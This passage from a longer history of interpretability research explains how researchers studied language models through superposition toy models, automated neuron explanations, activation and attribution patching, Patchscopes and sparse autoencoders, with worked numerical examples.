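Olah and his colleagues at Anthropic extended the circuits research to language models. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021) studied very small transformers with attention heads but no MLPs. It split each head into two parts, one that determines which earlier positions the head attends to and one that determines what it copies from them. In two-layer models, the team found pairs of heads that continue repeated text. If "Ada Lovelace" appeared earlier and the current word is "Ada", the second head attends to the word after the earlier "Ada" and raises the logit for "Lovelace". The team made much less progress on MLPs, because few neurons in language models seemed to have a single clear meaning.

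### More features than dimensions

Superposition offered an explanation for this, but in 2020 the evidence was a single circuit that spread the car feature over dog neurons. Nobody could check the hypothesis directly in a real network, because nobody had a list of the features the network was supposed to contain. Elhage, Hume and colleagues therefore trained small networks on features they had invented, in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022).

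Each input x is a list of numbers, one per feature. A number is 0 with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise random between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into a shorter vector *h* and then tries to rebuild it:

*h* = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀ*h* + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The column Wᵢ is the direction that stands for feature i. Written out for one feature, the output is

xᵢ′ = ReLU(Σⱼ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ) xⱼ + bᵢ)

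An active feature j therefore affects the output for feature i whenever their directions are not at right angles, an effect Elhage and colleagues call interference. Training minimises the squared error Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − xᵢ′)², where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

In the smallest case, the network has to store two features in a single number. It can keep the first and drop the second, with W = (1, 0), or give them opposite signs, with W = (1, −1). With the second option and zero biases, if only the first feature is active, with value 1, then *h* is 1 and the outputs before the ReLU are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the final output matches the input exactly. If both features are active with value 1, they cancel, so *h* is 0 and the network loses both.

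Which option is better depends on how often the features are active together. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let both features be equally important. If the network drops the second feature and always outputs its average, p/2, the expected error is

p/3 − p²/4

With opposite signs, errors occur only when both features are active, and the expected error is

p²/3

For p = 0.1 these come to 0.031 and 0.003, so sharing the dimension is about nine times better. For p = 0.9 they are 0.098 and 0.270, so dropping a feature is better. The better option switches at p = 4/7. Elhage and colleagues trained networks across a range of sparsities and importances and found similarly sharp switches, which they compared to phase changes in physics.

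The ReLU makes the sharing possible. For a similar network without one, the error is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ · Wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features, and the second is the loss from interference. In this formula, representing more features than there are dimensions never lowers the total loss. With the ReLU, when only feature i is active and its value is 1, each term of the second sum becomes Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ · Wⱼ + bⱼ)². Interference then adds nothing to the loss if Wᵢ · Wⱼ is negative, or if it is positive but small enough for a negative bias to cancel it.

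### Five features as a pentagon

Suppose the network has to store five equally important features in two dimensions. It can represent them as five arrows of length 1 pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon, with 72° between neighbours. The dot product of two different arrows is cos 72° = 0.31 if they are neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 if they are not.

If only feature 1 is active, with value 1, the sums before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU removes the negative ones, but the network still reports 0.31 for the two neighbours, features 2 and 5. A bias of −0.31 on every output removes these false readings as well. These are the outputs for several inputs:

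| Active features (value 1) | Bias | Output for features 1 to 5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0.31, 0, 0, 0.31 |
| 1 | −0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 | −0.31 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.31 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

The bias also lowers the correct reading from 1 to 0.69, but longer arrows can compensate. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, an active feature with a value of 1 would give a reading of 1 and the others would give 0, though active features with values below 1 would still come out too low. The trained networks also had arrows longer than 1 and slightly negative biases.

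The last row shows the worst case. Features 1 and 3 are active, and both are neighbours of feature 2, which is inactive. Each adds 0.31 to feature 2's sum, and the bias subtracts only 0.31, so the network wrongly outputs 0.31 for feature 2. Features 1 and 3 also lower each other's sums by 0.81. With the bias, that leaves 1 − 0.81 − 0.31, which is below zero, so the network outputs 0 for both.

Sparsity makes such errors rare. If each of the five features is active 5% of the time, two or more are active together in only 2.3% of inputs, compared with 81% if each is active half the time. When the features were equally important and active 5% of the time, the trained networks arranged them in a regular pentagon. In another experiment, the features differed in importance. With dense data, the network represented only the two most important, at right angles to each other. At 80% sparsity it represented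 four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90% it represented all five as a pentagon.

The third row shows that neighbours can be active together without any error. When Elhage and colleagues made certain features likely to occur together, the networks tended to put them at right angles, or side by side if there was no room for that. The networks tended to put features that never occur together opposite each other. If real networks do the same, the meanings that share a neuron are not a random mix.

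### From overlapping directions to polysemantic neurons

The pentagon does not explain polysemantic neurons, because the two axes of *h*, like those of the residual stream, have no special status. To study neurons, the team also applied a ReLU to the hidden layer. When the features were dense, each neuron represented one feature. As the features became sparser, more neurons represented several, and at some settings the same network contained both kinds of neuron.

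They also tested whether a network can compute with features in superposition or only store them. The task was to output the absolute value of each feature, which takes two neurons per feature:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

Forty neurons can do this separately for only 20 features. Given 100 sparse features, the networks shared neurons between features to approximate the answer for more than 20. Many of these neurons responded most strongly to one main feature and more weakly to others. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, where the examples that activate a neuron most strongly often suggest one clear meaning that doesn't fit the examples that activate it weakly.

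Superposition may also contribute to adversarial examples. When the output for one feature depends slightly on many others, an attacker can change all of those others a little, and the effects add up. In the toy networks, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. Elhage and colleagues hesitated to extend this finding to real networks, where adversarial examples had other good explanations.

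Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind quickly confirmed the basic results. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing at OpenAI reproduced several of the plots with little trouble. Tom McGrath at DeepMind, who had led the AlphaZero study, exactly solved the case of two features in one dimension. He found another solution, in which the network gives both features nearly the same weight and so stores roughly their sum. This solution appears when both features are important and often active.

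### What the toy model leaves open

The experiments prove that ordinary training can produce superposition and that sparse features and a ReLU are enough to make it worthwhile, but not that the same happens in real networks. The toy data consist of separate, sparse features because the team generated them that way. For real networks, Elhage and colleagues could not settle on a definition of "feature". Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, which they admitted was slightly circular. They also suspected that the neat geometry was partly a quirk of the toy model. Their main argument for superposition in real networks was that the toy model's predictions matched what researchers had seen of polysemantic neurons, but other explanations can fit the same observations.

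A neuron that seems polysemantic may instead detect something its inputs share. Unit 55 of mixed4e, for example, might respond to a feature that cat eyes and car headlights have in common. Goh and colleagues had considered this explanation and rejected it because the unit's feature visualizations showed a complete cat's head, with whiskers, as well as the chrome and corners of a car. Researchers reopened the question about this unit in October 2026.

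One neuron in CLIP responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip, and another responds to actors and velociraptors. In each case the words share a string of letters but have unrelated meanings. Goh and colleagues called such neurons "conjoined" and suggested another possible explanation, that they might be left over from early in training, when the network could not yet tell the words apart. They could not rule out coincidence, and they noted that superposition might produce the same pairings.

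A neuron can also respond to several features even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Suppose feature A produces the activations (2, 1) in two neurons and feature B produces (1, 2). Both neurons respond to both features, but a later layer can still separate the features perfectly. For example, doubling the first activation and subtracting the second gives 3 for A and 0 for B. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that a network can spread its features over all its neurons in this way without superposition.

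Training may also cause polysemanticity. In a comment published with the paper, Adam Jermyn, Evan Hubinger and Nicholas Schiefer described toy networks with enough neurons to avoid polysemanticity entirely. Changing the starting weights and the training method made the neurons monosemantic, meaning that each represented one feature, and in some cases this didn't seem to hurt performance. Under the superposition hypothesis, it should hurt performance when neurons are scarce, because a network that gives each feature its own neuron has to leave out the features that no longer fit. Elhage and colleagues expected the drop in performance to be large for language models, which have to represent many rare facts. They therefore also proposed leaving the network as it is and searching its activations for the overlapping directions, which researchers later did with sparse autoencoders.

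## Explaining large language models, 2023 to early 2024

In May 2023 OpenAI tried to automate the study of neurons by having one language model explain the neurons of another. An OpenAI team had needed months to understand ten curve detectors, and even GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI language model from 2019 that was small by 2023 standards, has 307,200 neurons in its MLPs.

### GPT-4 explains GPT-2's neurons

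The idea came from Nick Cammarata, who had worked on the curve detectors. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, applied GPT-4 to every neuron in three steps:

1. GPT-4 reads passages that activate the neuron strongly, with the activation marked at each token, and writes a short explanation, such as "names of colours".
2. GPT-4 reads other passages with only the explanation to go on, and predicts the neuron's activation at each token.
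3. A program calculates the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. This is the explanation's score.

A correlation of 1 means that the two sets of numbers rise and fall in exact proportion, and 0 means that they are unrelated. Suppose the explanation is "names of colours" and the passage has five tokens (the numbers are invented):

| | The | red | coat | looked | bright |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
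| Real activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The real activations average 3 and the predicted ones 2. Multiplying each pair's deviations from these averages and adding up the results gives 70, and the squared deviations add up to 80 in each row, so the score is

70 / √(80 × 80) = 0.875

The explanation left out the neuron's response to "bright", yet it scored above 0.8, the level at which OpenAI considered an explanation to account for most of a neuron's strongest activity.

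OpenAI's announcement, *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, reported that the vast majority of explanations scored poorly, though more than 1,000 neurons had explanations that scored at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) put the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of all neurons. OpenAI judged most of these neurons not very interesting, and the method worked worse on larger models.

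A neuron can score low because GPT-4 wrote a bad explanation, because GPT-4 made bad predictions from a good one, or because the neuron is polysemantic and has no short explanation. The scores therefore do not show that 99% of GPT-2's neurons are impossible to interpret. Human explanations scored better than GPT-4's. The team raised GPT-4's scores by asking it to think of counterexamples and then revise its explanation after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

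### Testing the best explanations

Even high-scoring explanations were often inaccurate. Huang and colleagues tested 300 neurons whose explanations had scored at least 0.8. For each neuron, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fitted the explanation, and the researchers put them into sentences and ran these through GPT-2 XL. On average, the neuron was active on 64% of them. The researchers also searched a large body of text for whatever activated each neuron, and the explanations covered only half of what they found. One neuron, explained as "days of the week", was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but inactive on "Thursday" in another.

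The score missed such errors because OpenAI computed it on only ten passages per neuron, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that responds only to "2000" but has the explanation "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random passages does is about 0.5%, so this half-wrong explanation will almost always get a perfect score.

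Their test was stricter than OpenAI's claim because it counted any activation above zero. The study of CLIP had shown that a neuron's weak activations can follow a different pattern from its strong ones, which may explain some of the failures. But it does not account for an explanation that predicts activity on "Thursday" when the neuron has none.

The researchers then tested whether GPT-2 used the neurons as the explanations implied. Given "The year after 2023 is", the model should answer 2024. If some neurons represent the year, giving them the values they take on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. The researchers built such tasks for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places, which together covered about 80,000 of the explanations. For each concept, they ranked the neurons by how well GPT-4's explanations matched it and swapped the values of the top-ranked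 ones. On most tasks, this changed the answer no more often than swapping randomly chosen neurons did. The exception was numbers, where the explanations did somewhat better.

A much simpler method did find neurons that affect the answers. The researchers chose neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words, and the top 20% in the first layer accounted for 80% of that layer's effect. In GPT-2 XL, 20% of a layer is still hundreds of neurons or more, and the researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

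They also doubted that ordinary language is precise enough to describe what a neuron responds to. More than 30% of GPT-4's explanations contained the phrase "related to". A reader given the explanation "mentions of pizza and related food items" cannot tell whether the neuron will respond to "mozzarella" or "lasagne".

OpenAI had also pointed out that the explanations describe which text activates a neuron, but not what the neuron then does. A neuron that is active on full stops might cause later layers to capitalize the next word, or it might help count sentences. OpenAI hoped that models would eventually form, test and revise hypotheses as a researcher does.

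Later pipelines kept the basic idea but changed most of the parts. Many explain the latents of sparse autoencoders instead of neurons, and some ask a model to pick out the passages that activate the unit, an easier task than predicting its activation token by token. Barez and colleagues also cover automated interpretability agents, which can choose and run their own experiments. OpenAI's interpretability team had broken up by then. In their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*, Atkinson and Feucht (2024) called it "departed but not forgotten". Researchers continued to use its data on GPT-2 and audited the GPT-2 XL neurons again in 2026.

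### Activation patching

Swapping values between two runs of a model, as in the test with the years, is called activation patching. Researchers use it to find out which parts of a language model matter for a particular answer. Take the prompts "City: Barcelona, Country:" and "City: Beijing, Country:". To test one attention head at one position in the text, a researcher does the following:

1. Run the model on the Beijing prompt and save the head's output.
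2. Run the model on the Barcelona prompt, but overwrite the head's output with the saved one.
3. Let all the later layers recompute their results from the altered value.
4. Measure how much the probability of "Spain" has changed.

If the probability falls from 90% to 30%, the head was passing on information about the city. The researcher then repeats the procedure for every other head, MLP or neuron of interest.

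Patching has two advantages over setting a component to zero. First, the model produces the new value on some text, whereas it may never produce a zero. Second, the two prompts differ only in the city, so a head that only detects that the answer should be a country has nearly the same output on both, and patching it changes little.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, copying a component's output from the Barcelona run into the Beijing run to test whether it is enough to bring back "Spain". The two directions can give different results. For example, if two heads do the same job, replacing either one in the Barcelona run has little effect because the other still works, but copying either one into the Beijing run may restore the answer.

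### Multiple choice in Chinchilla

Researchers had mostly used patching on small models, such as the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2. *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) applied patching to Chinchilla, which has 70 billion weights. The paper studied how Chinchilla answers multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering subjects from high-school biology to accounting.

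To answer a multiple-choice question, the model has to identify the correct answer and also give its letter, A, B, C or D. A smaller model in the Chinchilla family, with 7 billion weights, chose the correct letter 26% of the time, about as often as by guessing, but got 32% when the researchers scored it on the text of the answers. Chinchilla itself got 68% on letters. The researchers studied only how Chinchilla gets from the answer to the letter, not how it identifies the answer.

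Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 5,200 components. Because each component adds its output to the residual stream, the team could calculate how much it contributed directly to the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average for the four letters. Over 128 questions, 32 heads and 13 MLPs accounted for 80% of the positive contributions. The team then copied the outputs of these 45 components from a run on one question into a run on another question with a different answer. In the second run, Chinchilla now mostly gave the first question's correct letter.

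To learn what the heads did, the team looked at which tokens they attended to from the end of the prompt, where the model gives its answer. They sorted them into four rough groups:

- "Correct letter" heads attend to the letter of the correct answer and raise its logit.
- "Single letter" heads mostly attend to one fixed letter, whatever the answer is.
- "Uniform" heads attend about equally to all four letters.
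- "Amplification" heads attend to the last few tokens, and may strengthen an answer that is already there.

Before the correct letter heads act, other heads attend to the text of the correct answer and bring information about it to the end of the prompt. A correct letter head uses this information as its query, finds the matching letter among the keys, and copies it.

The correct letter heads seemed to carry out a general procedure, so Lieberum and colleagues investigated what the heads' queries and keys represented. They found that three dimensions were enough to describe the differences between the letters without loss of performance. (Four points always fit into three dimensions, so four perfectly consistent letters would never need more.) The obvious hypothesis was that these dimensions encode an item's place in a list, such as "second item", in which case the labels themselves should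 not matter.

Changing the punctuation between the answers or removing the introductory sentence made no significant difference. But when the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capitals, such as O, E, B and P, the three-dimensional version recovered only a third to a half of the performance, measured by the model's loss. With the labels 1, 2, 3 and 4, Chinchilla itself did badly, and the correct letter heads seemed to contribute nothing. The heads apparently use both a letter's position in the list and which letter it is.

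This failure was useful because the simple explanation had looked complete on ordinary questions. The team also couldn't satisfactorily explain why the two components with the largest direct contributions had a much smaller effect when it patched them and let the rest of the model respond. Later components may have compensated for the change. The study shows that the methods can be run on a large model and find relevant parts in it. It is weaker evidence that a person can then describe those parts correctly.

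### Attribution patching

Patching needs a separate run of the model for every component. That is manageable for 5,200 components but not for neurons. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens, counting each neuron once per position, Chinchilla has 2.7 billion of them. Neel Nanda had proposed a shortcut in 2022, called attribution patching or AtP, which estimates the effect of each patch from a gradient:

estimated effect = (saved activation − original activation) × gradient

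The gradient comes from the run without the patch. Suppose a neuron outputs 0.2 on the Barcelona prompt and 0.7 on the Beijing prompt, and the gradient of the log-probability of "Spain" with respect to the neuron is −3. The estimate is

(0.7 − 0.2) × (−3) = −1.5

so patching should lower the log-probability by about 1.5. One run on each prompt and one backward pass, which computes all the gradients together, give the estimates for every neuron in the model. Mathematicians call this a first-order estimate, because it assumes that the result keeps changing at its initial rate.

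In *AtP* (2024), Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied when this assumption fails. They used the estimates only to rank the components, then patched the highest-ranked ones to measure their real effects. Ranking a component too high wastes one run, but if an important component ranks too low, researchers may never discover it. The team found two common reasons for such misses.

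The first problem is the flat region that had troubled saliency maps in 2017. Suppose a head on the Barcelona prompt chooses between two tokens. The city's token has a score 6 points higher than the other, so the head gives it 99.75% of its attention. Patching in the key from the Beijing prompt removes this lead and lowers the attention to 50%. If full attention adds 4 to the logit of "Spain", the real effect is

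(0.5 − 0.9975) × 4 = −1.99

But at 99.75% the attention hardly changes when the score changes slightly. The gradient of the logit with respect to the score is about 0.01, so the estimate is −6 × 0.01 = −0.06, more than 30 times too small. The improved method, AtP*, recalculates the attention exactly for each patched query or key and uses the gradient only for the steps after that. In this example the corrected estimate is −1.99. For all queries and keys together, the correction takes less compute than two extra runs of the model.

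The estimate can also miss a component that has two effects that nearly cancel. Suppose the component raises a logit directly by 2.0 and lowers it by 1.6 through a later layer, for a total effect of 0.4. If the gradient overstates the second effect by a quarter, the estimate is 2.0 − 2.0 = 0, and the component drops to the bottom of the ranking. AtP* repeats the estimate once for each layer, each time ignoring whatever passes through that layer, and averages the sizes of the results. When it ignores the later layer in this example, the estimate is 2.0, so the average is above zero and the component moves back up the ranking. This takes one backward pass per layer. The correction helps less when researchers average over many prompts, since effects that cancel on one prompt often do not on another.

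Kramár and colleagues tested the methods on Pythia, a family of openly available language models with up to 12 billion weights. Plain attribution patching found the most important components with less computation than the alternatives, which patched components in groups, and AtP* did better still. AtP* was only somewhat less effective on two unrelated passages of text than on matched prompts like those about cities. To check for important components it had missed, the team patched random subsets of the low-ranked components and calculated an upper limit on the effect of any single one. But they tested few pairs of prompts, and they judged AtP* by how well it matched the results of patching, so any flaws in patching also affect AtP*.

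Researchers still use the estimates, which still need correcting. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) found that four components accounted for 80% of the error in a test on GPT-2, which suggests that measuring a few effects exactly can remove most of it. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), Arora, Wu and colleagues used gradient-based attribution to trace circuits through individual MLP neurons, which many researchers had given up on as units of study.

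### How a model looks up an athlete's sport

Patching can find the layers where a model recalls a fact, but it does not show how the neurons in those layers recall it. In *Fact Finding*, a series of five Google DeepMind posts, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work this out for one kind of fact, the sport an athlete plays. Given "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a Pythia model with 2.8 billion weights continues with "basketball". The team used the names of about 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football.

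The researchers chose to study how models store facts because they expected to find superposition there. A model benefits from storing as many facts as it can, and it never needs to recall two athletes at the same token. Earlier circuit studies had mostly examined behaviour that depends on a few components.

The team first reduced the problem to five MLP layers. The input was the sum of a first-name vector and a surname vector, and the output was a direction for each sport. This smaller model, taken from Pythia without retraining, predicted the right sport for 86% of a filtered set of athletes.

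The layers cannot simply add up evidence from the two names. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both play basketball, but that is no reason to think that a Michael Duncan does. The model has to respond to the combination, which a single neuron can do:

ReLU(Michael + Jordan − 1)

Each name counts as 1 if it is present and 0 if not. The neuron outputs 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Duncan or Tim Jordan. In its third post, Google DeepMind tested whether the model has many neurons like this, each responding to certain full names and directly supplying all the facts the model has learned about those people.

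The experiments ruled this out. If every neuron worked directly from the names, the five layers would not depend on each other's results, but cutting the connections between them clearly reduced performance. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about one person. The team tested this by removing neurons one at a time and checking nine facts that the model knew about Michael Jordan. The neurons that mattered for one fact mostly differed from those that mattered for another.

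A further test measured how much of the response to full names arose in the neurons themselves. For any quantity E in the model, the team calculated

E(Michael Jordan) − E(Tim Jordan) − E(Michael Duncan) + E(Tim Duncan)

with averages over many other names in place of "Tim" and "Duncan". A neuron that recognises the combination gives 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1. One that adds the two names gives 2 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 0. For the neurons that directly influenced the sport, typically only about 23% of the total came from the neuron's own non-linear step. The rest was already present in its input, so earlier layers had done much of the work.

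The team's other hypothesis was that early layers scramble each full name into a vector unlike that of any other name, and later layers look up the sport from that vector. The scrambling would treat all names alike, so a probe should find no trace of the sport until the lookup begins. Instead, the probes improved fairly smoothly from layer to layer, and even the early layers responded more strongly to the names of real athletes than to invented combinations. However, the early layers did partly scramble the names. The team concluded that a weaker version of the hypothesis may be true but is extremely hard to refute.

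One neuron could be interpreted. Given a randomly chosen baseball player and another athlete, it was more active on the baseball player 89% of the time. Replacing its activation with its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. But on Wikipedia text it also responded to "External" in the heading "External Links", so even this neuron probably has more than one meaning.

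The posts say the work mostly failed to reach its main goal, and Nanda and colleagues gave a reason not to pursue it further. They argued that no rule connects the name Michael Jordan to basketball, so a model can only memorise the link, and a store of memorised links may contain no intermediate steps that a person could understand. They advised researchers to treat the early layers as a lookup table and study its output with probes or sparse autoencoders. They also took the result as evidence against the goal of reverse-engineering a whole model, though they thought interpretability could be useful without achieving that.

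The team had stronger evidence against the two hypotheses than for giving up. They studied one kind of fact in one model, and did not prove that there was nothing more to find. Recalling a fact is also more complicated than looking up a name. In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) examined prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of" and found several independent mechanisms that each add to the correct answer. Someone who studies only one of these mechanisms will underestimate how much the model can recall.

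### Having a model describe its own activations

If the useful information is in the vectors that the early layers produce, researchers need a way to read those vectors. A probe can only choose among the labels it was trained on. At Google Research, Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, used patching to get a description in words:

1. Run the model on a text and save the vector at one position after a chosen layer, for example at the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales".
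2. Write a second prompt that asks for the information wanted and contains a placeholder, "x". Here the prompt lists a few names with descriptions and ends with "x".
3. Run the model on this prompt, but replace the vector at "x" with the saved one.
4. Let the model continue the text.

If the two runs use different models, the saved vector may first need a learned transformation to fit the second one. With a single model, the method needs no training. This is what Vicuna, an open chat model with 13 billion weights, wrote for vectors from successive layers:

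| Layer | Description |
| --- | --- |
| 1–2 | A country in the United Kingdom |
| 3 | A country in Europe |
| 4 | A title held by female sovereigns or queens consort |
| 5 | The title of the Prince of Wales's wife |
| 6 | Diana, the first wife of Prince Charles |

The early descriptions fit only the last word, "Wales", and later ones reflect more of the name. The team repeated this with 400 names from a set of questions about well-known and obscure subjects. On average, the descriptions became more similar to Wikipedia's over the first five layers, and they were much worse for obscure names.

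The researchers also compared Patchscopes with linear probes on 12 kinds of fact, using the model GPT-J. To find a company's chief executive, for example, they patched the vector for the company's name into a prompt that asked for its CEO. Patchscopes found the right name 47.8% of the time and the probes 5.0%. Patchscopes was significantly better on six of the 12 tasks and significantly worse on one.

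The test conditions favoured Patchscopes over probes. Patchscopes counted as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in the next 20 tokens, for any choice of the layer that received the patch, while a probe had one guess. Several tasks also had fewer than 40 examples, which is very few for training a probe to choose among many names.

Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that a correct answer can also come from the second run. If the saved vector represents only "Apple", the later layers may recall the name of Apple's chief executive, just as they would if the prompt contained that word. The method therefore shows only that the model can get from the vector to the answer without the original text. The fluent description of Diana at layer 6 may include facts that were not in the vector.

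The team also used the method to repair Vicuna's reasoning. The model could name the company that created Visual Basic Script and the chief executive of Microsoft, but it often failed when one question combined both steps. The team collected 46 such questions, computed a vector for the inner part ("the company that created Visual Basic Script"), and patched it into the outer part ("The current CEO of"). Accuracy rose from 20% to 50%, compared with 36% when they told the model to think step by step. They presented this as a demonstration rather than a practical method because they had to know how each question divided into parts, and they counted an answer as correct if patching worked for any pair of layers.

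## Sparse autoencoders at scale and their tests, 2024 to 2025

Probes and Patchscopes require researchers to decide in advance what to look for, whereas a sparse autoencoder (SAE), the method Gorton applied to InceptionV1, learns its directions from the activations alone. Researchers then try to work out what each direction represents. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, by Cunningham and colleagues, and Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity*, both published in 2023, made the method popular for language models. OpenAI and Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 improving it and applying it to larger models. In March 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it was making this research a lower priority.

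### Two competing aims

An autoencoder has an encoder, which computes the activations f of its latents from the model's activation vector x, and a decoder, which rebuilds x from them. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, describe the standard version, which follows Anthropic's:

f = ReLU(E(x − b) + c)

x̂ = Df + b

E and D hold the weights, b and c are biases, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Each column of D is the direction that belongs to one latent, and there are many more latents than entries in x. Training minimises

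‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

averaged over many activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is an L1 penalty on the latents' activations, which are never negative, and λ sets its strength.

Suppose x is (0.6, 0.8). Two latents with directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) can rebuild it exactly with activations of 0.6 and 0.8, for a total of 1.4. A single latent with direction (0.6, 0.8) can do the same with an activation of 1. The second solution has the smaller penalty, so if vectors like this are common, training tends to produce a latent for them. Training also keeps every direction at length 1. Otherwise, it could lower the penalty by doubling the lengths and halving the activations, without making the activations any sparser.

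The two aims conflict because using more latents makes it easier to rebuild x accurately but harder for a person to read the result. Researchers measure sparsity by L0, the average number of latents active on a token. An autoencoder can do well on both aims and still not be useful. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024), the main OpenAI paper on the method, points out that an autoencoder with unlimited latents could assign a separate one to every possible vector. It would then reconstruct every vector perfectly with one active latent at a time, but it would explain nothing.

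### How the penalty shrinks activations

The L1 penalty also makes the activations too small. Suppose a latent has the right direction and its correct activation is 1. Training looks for the activation z that minimises

(z − 1)²/2 + 0.2z

(Halving the squared error only simplifies the arithmetic.) At z = 1 the total is 0.2. At z = 0.8 it is 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18, the minimum, so the latent outputs 0.8. This makes the reconstruction less accurate without making the decomposition sparser, because the latent is still active.

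Correcting the activations afterwards only partly fixes the problem, because the penalty also affects which directions the autoencoder learns. For each input, Gao and colleagues kept the same latents active and recomputed the activations to give the best reconstruction. In standard autoencoders, the activations rose on average and the reconstructions improved, but they were still worse than those from OpenAI's method.

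### Gated, JumpReLU and TopK autoencoders

DeepMind's Gated autoencoder calculates separately whether a latent is active and how strongly:

f = gate(x) × ReLU(M(x − b) + m)

The gate is 1 or 0 for each latent, and the sparsity penalty applies only to the part of the network that sets it. Converting values to 0 or 1 gives no useful gradient, so the team penalised the gate's values before this conversion. They also added a training task in which these values alone had to reconstruct x. This made each training step take about 50% more computation, so they compared the Gated autoencoders with standard ones that had 50% more latents. On models with up to 7 billion weights, the Gated version typically needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction. In a small blind study, people found its latents about as interpretable as the standard ones, but the results were not clear enough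 to show which were more interpretable.

In July 2024, the team simplified the design. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, replaced the ReLU with a function that has a separate threshold θ for each latent:

JumpReLU(z) = z if z is above θ, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the encoder computes 1.0 for a latent when its feature is present and 0.3 when it is absent, because other features interfere. A ReLU passes on both values, so the latent is active even when the feature is absent. Lowering the bias by 0.3 removes this false activation but also reduces the correct one to 0.7. The pentagon in *Toy Models of Superposition* had the same problem. A JumpReLU with a threshold of 0.5 avoids it by keeping the 1.0 unchanged and setting the 0.3 to 0.

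The new version penalises the number of active latents instead of the sum of their activations, so it avoids shrinkage. But gradient descent cannot adjust the thresholds directly, because a tiny change in a threshold θ makes no difference for almost any single input. Over many inputs, raising θ slightly switches off the few activations that were just above it. The team therefore estimated the gradient from inputs on which the latent's value was very close to its threshold. Training lowers the threshold if switching the latent off on those inputs would raise the reconstruction error by more than the penalty λ on average, and raises the threshold if the increase would be smaller.

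OpenAI used a simpler solution, the TopK autoencoder, which keeps the k largest latents and sets the rest to zero. With k = 2, the values (0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3) become (0.9, 0, 0.6, 0). Training needs no sparsity penalty, and researchers choose the number of active latents directly.

The disadvantage of TopK is that it gives every token the same number of latents, however much there is to represent. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, applied the limit to a whole batch of tokens instead. If one token has the values (0.9, 0.8, 0.7), another has (0.6, 0.2, 0.1), and the limit is an average of two latents per token, BatchTopK keeps the four largest values, three from the first token and one from the second. In tests on GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, BatchTopK reconstructed activations better than TopK and about as well as JumpReLU. *Investigating task-specific prompts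 and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained a TopK autoencoder on GPT-4o but switched to JumpReLU when using the latents for classification, because TopK makes each latent's activation depend on the others.

Each laboratory's own method did best in its own comparison. OpenAI found TopK the best overall, but its comparison included an earlier relative of JumpReLU rather than DeepMind's version, which came out a month later. DeepMind compared autoencoders with about 131,000 latents at three layers of Gemma 2 9B. JumpReLU consistently reconstructed the activations better than Gated and at least as well as TopK. Despite the differences in reconstruction, randomly chosen latents from all three were similarly interpretable.

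### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

OpenAI's largest autoencoder had 16 million latents. Gao and colleagues trained it on GPT-4's residual stream activations for 40 billion tokens, taken five sixths of the way through the network. They chose a late layer because it should contain many features without yet being specialised for predicting the next token. The project belonged to OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left the company before the paper appeared in June 2024.

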